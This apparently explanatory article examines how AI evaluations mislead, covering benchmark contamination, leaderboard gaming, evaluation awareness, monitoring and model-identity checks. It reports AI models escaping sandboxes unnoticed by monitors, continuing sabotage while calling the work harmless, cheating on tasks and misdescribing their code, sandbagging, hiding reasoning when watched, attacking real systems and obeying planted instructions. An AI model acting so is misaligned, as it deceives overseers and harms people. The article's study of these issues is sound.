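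### The withdrawal of support for SWE-bench Verified

A score can be free of random error and still mislead if the model saw the questions in training or the grader makes mistakes. Both happened with SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of AI coding for about 18 months. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. Each problem gives the model a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project. The model's code counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

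In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the problem but gave the function another name would fail the tests.

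The 59% figure covers only the problems OpenAI chose to examine, which were ones that models tended to fail. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so there would have been little room left to measure progress.

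Some models did have information about the tasks beyond what they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and in its chain of thought the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in different ways over 15 turns for each problem. All three reproduced original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

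This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test material got into the training data. It doesn't show how many points the contamination added. Researchers can estimate that by testing the same skill on newer material, as the research group Epoch AI did with the video game *Slay the Spire*. The game is nearly a decade old, so models know a lot about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the game's hardest setting and 35% at the hardest setting of its 2026 sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of prior knowledge, but it suggests the model wasn't relying on memory alone.

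OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. At that rate, even a model that passed every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass, which inflates scores. A model might also have guessed or remembered what the stricter tests required.

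OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and The Decoder notes that the company may have had a strategic reason to retire one on which contamination could inflate its rivals' scores. This is a reason to check OpenAI's audit. OpenAI made that easier by naming specific tasks and publishing the prompts and answers, including examples that reflect badly on its own model.

### Two models that tie on an index but not at work

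SWE-bench Verified covers changes to 12 Python projects, so it would not test software engineering in general even if its questions were better. Indexes are an attempt to solve this problem by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale of general capability. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that converts an index value into an expected score on that benchmark.

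A single score can hide differences in how models perform on particular kinds of tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an index score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning experiments. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks each, with one attempt and about as much context as a new employee would have. Graders scored each result by the share of quality requirements it met, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task scored at 65% is still a failed task, because the missed requirements may be the hardest ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer,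 then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests the newer versions and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index. Neither model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

A 17-point gap on a test of only 11 tasks is less certain than it looks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks (an invented figure), the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The gap would then be a little over two standard errors. That is probably a real difference, but its true size could easily be 5 points or 30.

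The result also may not carry over to other work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but they consider the model bad at software engineering. A company choosing between models would learn more from testing them on 20 of its own tasks than from the GDPx ranking.

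### How Arena turns votes into scores

Some questions, such as which of two poems is better, have no answer key. Arena (formerly LMArena) uses public votes for these. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names.

Arena gives each model a rating *R*, and the probability that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

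P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The rating method calculates all the ratings together, choosing the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong model therefore raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one, and two models can be compared even if they were never matched against each other.

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, excluding ties, while a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4%. Distinguishing a 10-point lead from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 4,600 direct votes. A user would hardly notice such a small difference, but some prediction markets pay out based on which model is ahead.

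Votes measure preference, which is not always the same as quality. Visitors tend to favour long answers with headings and bullet points, and few check every fact. In August 2024 Arena introduced style control, which estimates how much differences in length and formatting between the two answers sway voters, then removes that effect from the ratings. A model's rating falls if it wins mainly because its answers are longer.

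Style control may penalise real quality, since some answers are longer because they are more thorough. It also can't correct for anything it doesn't measure, such as flattery or a chatty tone.

### The Llama 4 episode

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, and announced an Arena rating of 1417, which put it second overall, or fifth with style control. The rating was for an "experimental chat version", which Meta said in a note in the announcement was optimised for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model, and they soon noticed that the Arena version wrote longer answers full of emojis.

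Arena responded within days. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised to please voters, and it published more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups so that people could judge the answers themselves. It also added the downloadable version, which entered the leaderboard at about 32nd place, and updated its policies to require fair and reproducible evaluations.

The original rating was a sound measurement of the experimental model, since voters preferred its answers, but it was poor evidence about the model people could download. Meta had disclosed the difference in a note beneath the chart, but most readers of a launch announcement look at the chart and skip the note.

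Selective reporting may also have played a part. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the launch, though Arena disputed parts of the paper. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. This inflation shrinks as new votes arrive after the company picks a variant, so a rating from launch week is less reliable than one from a month later.

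### Developers' scores and outsiders' reruns

The score a developer reports for its own model can be higher or lower than the one a competitor reports, as figures from 2026 show. Anthropic reported 75.4% for its model Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, while Meta's table listed 68.3%. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for the same model, while Meta listed 50.3%. Marie attributes such gaps to differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. Google's table also listed 75.4% for OSWorld 2.0, but Google had copied the figure from Anthropic, so the agreement adds no evidence.

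The order of the models was more consistent than their scores. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's results and by 3.6 in Meta's, though Meta's scores were roughly twice as high. Comparing models within one table is therefore safer than comparing scores across tables, as long as the table's publisher ran every model the same way.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tests all models on its public dashboard with a uniform setup, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This removes the advantage a developer gets from tuning the harness for its own model. But a uniform setup may suit one model better than another, and customers often use a model with its developer's own harness. The operators of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, instead ran Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Fable 5 passed 22.8%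 of the tasks it handled alone, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5. Including the tasks on which Opus 4.8 stepped in, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%.

Outsiders also need to keep their questions secret from the developer, or the developer may train its next model on them. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme that avoids the problem by testing volunteered models on hidden data in an environment NIST controls.

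When a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail containing the results of any audits, requirements that the tests assume but the prompt omits, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the questions. An operator could publish most of this without revealing the questions.

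In October, Epoch AI began publishing benchmark reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. In a batch that Mantell and Stewart reported later that month, one benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four more did not provide enough information for a verdict.

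## Can testing show that a model lacks a capability or a tendency?

Benchmark scores count both successes and failures, but successes are better evidence about a model's capabilities. A single verified solution to a hard problem shows that the model can solve it. A failure may mean that the problem is too hard for the model, or that the testers gave it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time.

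Suppose a careless set-up makes 60% of capable models fail a task that incapable models always fail (these numbers are invented). One failure then lowers the probability that a model is capable from 50% to only 38%. If better elicitation cuts the 60% to 5%, the same failure lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%. How strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks the capability therefore depends largely on how much effort testers put into elicitation.

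Successes also need checking, because a model can pass a test without showing the skill, for example by finding the answer in a file the testers forgot to delete. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the institute has found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

### OpenAI's mathematics release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% of them came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anyone can run Lean, so people can accept these proofs without trusting OpenAI. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one people wanted proved.

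Manuscripts without such a check depend on careful readers to catch errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two.

Lean can't confirm who found a proof. If a mathematician had guided the model towards the key idea, the code would still pass. The claim that a model worked alone comes from its developer, and an outsider would need the prompts and transcripts to check it.

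The success rate also depends on OpenAI's word. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI had left this number out of a smaller release in August. The paper from that release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If the August success rate was also 9%, and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solution cost about $22,000 with the failures included.

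Even the 9% figure is hard to interpret, since it includes partial progress and depends on how OpenAI chose the problems. It doesn't show that the model can't solve the other 3,600 or so. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model got only one prompt for most problems, and few mathematicians would call a problem impossible after one try.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

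A model can also fail because it refuses to try. AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the least protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The rate for earlier models was below 15%.

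AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. That is the right choice for measuring a capability, because a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have escaped. A measure of how often the model escapes when told to would include the refusals, and the rate would be about 16%.

Measured tendencies can depend just as much on the set-up. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* mentions research in which one change to a model's harness raised the measured rate of scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) from 0% to 59%. A tester who had used only the original harness could have reported that the model didn't scheme.

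Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to deal with. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting it. One team trained several models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Training a suspect model on correct examples of the task could restore a hidden ability, but it could also improve a model that wasn't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove sandbagging.

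### The rule of three

Pieces Technologies would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support its advertised hallucination rate, by a calculation known as the rule of three. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

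(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound is about 1%.

AISI published a result of almost exactly this size in April 2026. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios that cast a model as a research assistant inside an AI company. Each gave the model a task, such as adjusting a future model's behaviour, that it could deliberately do badly. To separate possible motives, some scenarios included a threat to replace the model, some left it out, and others kept it but swapped safety research for general research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). AISI tested four Claude models and found no unprompted sabotage.

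The rule of three implies that each model's rate of sabotage in such scenarios is probably below about 1%. Within that bound, a company whose models carry out 100,000 research tasks a month could still have up to 1,000 cases of sabotage each month.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, but scenarios built from the same few elements are not. If the 297 trials amount to only 50 different situations, the bound rises to about 6%. The bound further assumes that grading catches all sabotage. AISI used language models as graders, and people reviewed the results. If this process would catch only half of all sabotage, the bound doubles, because 297 trials then provide only as much evidence as about 149 trials with perfect detection.

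A clean result also covers only the situations tested. AISI ran a second test in which the models took over a task after another model had begun to sabotage it. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work as harmless in its output. AISI treats this test as less direct evidence than the first because a deployed model might seldom take over a task that is already being sabotaged. The test still shows that Mythos Preview's zero in the first test did not mean it would refuse to take part in sabotage.

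### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In AISI's sabotage study, all four models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real deployment data when asked to.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which AISI published in December 2026, describes its tests of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a similar model always behaved well when it considered that it might be in a test, only 12 trials in a clean record of 300 would be evidence of how it behaves at other times. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour at those times would be 22% instead of 1%.

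This is the worst case. A model can consider that it may be in a test without concluding that it is or acting any differently. It might also wonder about tests just as often during ordinary work, in which case the test would still be a fair sample of its behaviour. To judge the 96%, a reader needs to know how often the model suspects a test in real use and how that suspicion affects its behaviour.

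peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect on behaviour. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line at the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and covered one environment. But if the effect is real, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could make cheating look about five times rarer than it is.

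Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws, although its cheating rate was near zero on most of the honeypots. On one honeypot, peralice at first thought the graders' reports of cheating were false alarms, because the model's own account of its solution sounded honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had given.

Anthropic's investigators examine the model's internal activity in each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures don't contradict AISI's 96%, because they count only cases where awareness apparently influenced a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic's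 system card gives little or no indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, since a safety team can't correct a test result for a bias of unknown size and direction.

Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the simulations that followed its attack on a real software project. Better training and greater awareness of being tested would produce the same clean transcripts, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement.

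Bad behaviour is much easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. A model that expects to be observed has more reason to behave well, so misconduct in a suspected test can't easily be attributed to the test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, which is good evidence of a tendency to do so in that set-up. The true rate is plausibly between 11% and 35%.

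### How developers and testers respond

The most obvious response is to make tests more like real work, with believable files, tools and users. Testers can also compare how a model behaves when they tell it about the test and when they don't, or look for signs of test awareness in its internal activity.

Developers can also monitor models outside tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models often detect tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that look for misbehaviour. This avoids artificial scenarios, but the developer holds the records, and a model may behave differently if it knows it is being monitored. When OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning, 凤凰网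 reports.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

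Making a test more realistic can make it less safe. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access to match what a real attacker would have, and the model used it against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, which allowed most testing to resume around the start of October. These changes were necessary, but a hacking test with less internet access may reveal less of what a model can do and may be easier to recognise as a test.

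A tester can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deception in models, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. The model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

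### Who does the outside testing

Apollo is one of four organisations often named in system cards. AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. (An AISI post of October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI renamed.) METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete.

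All four generally depend on developers for early access. AISI often gets pre-release versions, sometimes with the safeguards turned off, which removes one common reason for a model to fail. Testing time is usually short. METR, for example, had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. A month is enough to find many of a model's capabilities, but it is a short time to try every way of eliciting them.

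Developers can also refuse to have a model tested. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no one is required to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses. So if AISI has reported no problems with a model, that may be only because AISI never tested it.

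Publication usually takes negotiation as well. METR wrote its own report on GPT-5, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it first. AISI's findings often reach the public through the developer's system card. When AISI publishes them directly, it may not name the developer. In the sandbox experiment, the newest model escaped without setting off an alarm in 32% of its attempts, and AISI identified it only by the code name DERWENT. A regulator can learn something about the industry from this result, but a customer can't use it to choose a supplier.

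### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI doesn't need a developer's cooperation to test a model whose weights are public. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published at the end of September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

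DeepSeek's models trailed the American models on almost every measure, most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow hostile instructions planted in their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

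The 94% demonstrates a weakness that anyone with the weights and the prompts could try to reproduce. The 8% suggests that the weakness is nearly absent, but that conclusion deserves less confidence because the figure covers only one well-known technique, which American developers had good reason to train against, and an attacker can keep trying others. The capability gap is also partly a claim that DeepSeek's models lack abilities, and a harness that suited them better might have raised their scores.

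The comparison was also uneven because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself but used GPT-5 and Opus 4 as services, whose owners can add safeguards around the model. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between these models, but not for deciding whose training was better. Including gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, partly addresses this problem.

Critics had reason to question CAISI's motive. The Trump administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoors or data theft and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat. A motive can affect which tests an agency chooses and which results it emphasizes,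 even though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The jailbreak and hijacking results are the easiest for others to check and probably the most useful, though they describe models that DeepSeek has since replaced.

### How to support a claim of absence

To show that its model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer needs a test that a model with the capability would be expected to pass. Refusals can hide a capability, so developers often test a "helpful-only" variant, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 in simulated influence campaigns, and the variant scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared too easy to distinguish strong models from one another. Anthropic was right not to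 claim that the model lacked the capability, since the scores did not support that conclusion.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, it fine-tuned a copy to be as good as possible at biological and cybersecurity tasks, imitating what a well-funded attacker might do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even this version did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This is much better evidence of the model's limits than a failure by the ordinary version, because an attacker with less skill and computing power would probably get less out of the model than OpenAI did. But the test can't rule out that a training method invented later will get more out of it, and nobody can recall weights once they are public.

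That argument relies on a reference model, as do many claims that a model lacks a capability or tendency. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5 and chose protections on that basis. Such comparisons take less work than assessing each model from scratch, but any mistake about the reference model carries over to every model compared with it.

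Researchers can also test for a capability that the dangerous behaviour requires. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* measures whether a model can work out facts about its own deployment and find ways around oversight. A model that can do neither very likely can't scheme successfully, and the paper made this argument for the Gemini models of the time. The argument doesn't require the model to be honest about its intentions, but it could fail if the model deliberately underperforms on the tests. It also no longer applies once a model passes them, and models' awareness of their situation has grown quickly.

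The evidence that something has not happened is a search of the records. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. In August, staff gathering material for METR found a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the scan had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

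Finding known cases again is a sensible check on a search, but four is a small number. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The wider coverage is more convincing, because the first search failed by covering too few places.

### A trial with people in a laboratory

Some claims that a model lacks a capability are about what people can do with its help. In biology, the fear is that a model could help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. Testing the model alone cannot settle whether it could, because a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or lack the manual skill to use it.

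*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. They attempted tasks that together stand in for the work of building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

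These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers this small, the trial is compatible with AI help cutting the chance of success to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. A trial large enough to rule out a doubling from 6.6% would need several hundred people in each group.

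The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, which later models have far surpassed. Anthropic treats Opus 5, from 2026, as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. That classification determines which safeguards apply. It does not measure what novices achieve with the model, and neither does the trial, which included no models released in 2026.

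## How can anyone prove which model it is?

A benchmark score or a laboratory trial is evidence about a particular model, so anyone who relies on it needs to know which model that was. They may be asking whether a service is running the model it advertises (identity) or whether a developer built that model from someone else's (provenance). These are separate questions, because a reseller can serve the genuine Kimi K3 while people still argue about whether Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs.

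A customer can usually compare only outputs, while an investigator tracing a model's origin may have weights, training records or another company's account logs.

### Testing a service against a reference

To test identity, a customer needs a reference, meaning a trusted copy of the advertised model. This can be a copy on the customer's own hardware, if the weights are public, or access bought from the developer. For any prompt *x*, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer *y*. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* writes the reference's probabilities as P_spec and the service's as P_actual, and frames the audit as a choice between two hypotheses:

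H₀ (honest service): P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x

H₁ (substitution): P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for some prompt x

The tester sends the same prompts to both systems and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Some difference is normal because models choose words partly at random. To find out how much is normal, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, measures the difference between the groups, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the differences between the random groups, the tester rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that both sets of answers come from the same distribution.

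The test can flag an honest service (a false positive) or pass a dishonest one (a false negative). With a fixed number of queries, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A pass means only that the tester did not find enough difference to flag the service, possibly because they used too few queries.

H₀ is also stricter than most customers need. It is false if anything changes the outputs, including a harmless system prompt or a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is). Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that changing the settings could lead to a rejection even with the same model. *API-TAIL* cites controlled experiments in which the software that runs a model changed its outputs even though the weights and settings were fixed. In the 2025 substitution paper, the researchers turned the randomness off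 and sent 100 prompts to their own copies of two open models and to commercial services offering the same models. The outputs never matched exactly. A rejection is therefore evidence that something differs, but the tester needs further evidence to show that the model differs.

### Why quantisation is hard to detect

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 16, for example, halves the memory the weights need. This is tempting for a provider because it saves money, and it is hard to detect because the answers barely change.

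The 2025 team trained text classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their quantised copies, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy ranged from about 49% to 52%, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in one series. Benchmarks were not much help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, the quantised copy scored higher, with 33.2% against 29.6%.

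A provider can make detection even harder by substituting another model on only some requests. When a quantised model handled 20% of requests, the statistical test flagged the service about 5% of the time, about as often as it would flag an honest service. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it provides almost no evidence of substitution.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many queries an audit needs. Let ε be the share of requests that the provider swaps, *q* the probability that a swapped answer gives itself away, and δ the chance of missing the swap that the tester will accept:

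m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

If the provider uses a different model for 10% of requests and the detector flags 20% of the swapped answers, the tester needs about 150 queries for a 95% chance of flagging at least one. If the detector flags only 2% of them, the tester needs 1,500 queries by the same formula. In practice the tester would probably learn nothing from those queries, because the paper allows for the detector wrongly flagging about 5% of answers from the genuine model. In the paper's tests, some questions could reveal quantisation in some models, but no single kind of question worked for all of them.

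Log probabilities, the numbers behind a model's choice of each word, are much more sensitive. In the 2025 paper, they are rated as the strongest evidence available from software alone. But the tester needs the model's weights to calculate the expected values, and the provider has to disclose the values its own system produces. Anthropic's API did not provide any in March 2025. A customer who cares about quantisation would do better to write the precision into the contract than to rely on detecting a change.

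### Tests of resellers in 2026

The weight of the 11 failed identity checks in the audit by Zhang and colleagues depends on the check's error rates. The team measured these rates on six of its own endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. The main tool, LLMmap, compares a model's answers to a set of questions with those of known models. It wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with the claimed model and missed 5% of the substitutions, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.03, or about 32. Someone who started at even odds would be 97% sure of a swap after one failed check.

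Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, got far worse results from LLMmap when they tested five models with the kinds of settings that real services use, such as a customer-support role, retrieved documents or a higher temperature. LLMmap flagged 46 of 60 substitutes but also 19 of 30 honest endpoints. That is a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so a flag would raise a 50% probability of substitution to about 55%. Model equality testing, the other method in Zhang's audit, flagged all 60 substitutes but also 29 of the 30 honest endpoints.

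Fang's team was promoting a rival method and adapted the older tools itself, so the comparison may make those tools look worse than they are. It is still a good reason to treat the 11 failures as suspicious rather than proven dishonest, since some of them may be honest resellers with unusual settings.

An endpoint could pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. At all three resellers, the endpoint sold as Gemini-2.5-flash matched that model in the test, even though its performance on medical questions had collapsed. Another endpoint, sold by one reseller as GPT-4o-mini, most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Customers could have missed such a swap because the two models perform similarly on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.6%. The gap is wider on a competition mathematics test, where they score 3.3% and 14.4%.

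The method in *KBF* identifies a model by its answers to questions about obscure numerical facts. Most models agree about well-known facts, and a model asked about something extremely obscure gives a different answer each time. The method therefore uses questions in between, which a model answers the same way every time and other models answer differently. The answers don't have to be correct, because a mistake that a model reliably repeats identifies it just as well.

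Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had 224 such questions. When the researchers asked them again through the reference service, about three answers (1.3%) changed. Allowing for chance, they treated a true rate of up to roughly 4.4%, or about ten answers, as normal. One reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" differed on 43.8%, or about 98 answers if all of them were usable, which random variation can't plausibly explain.

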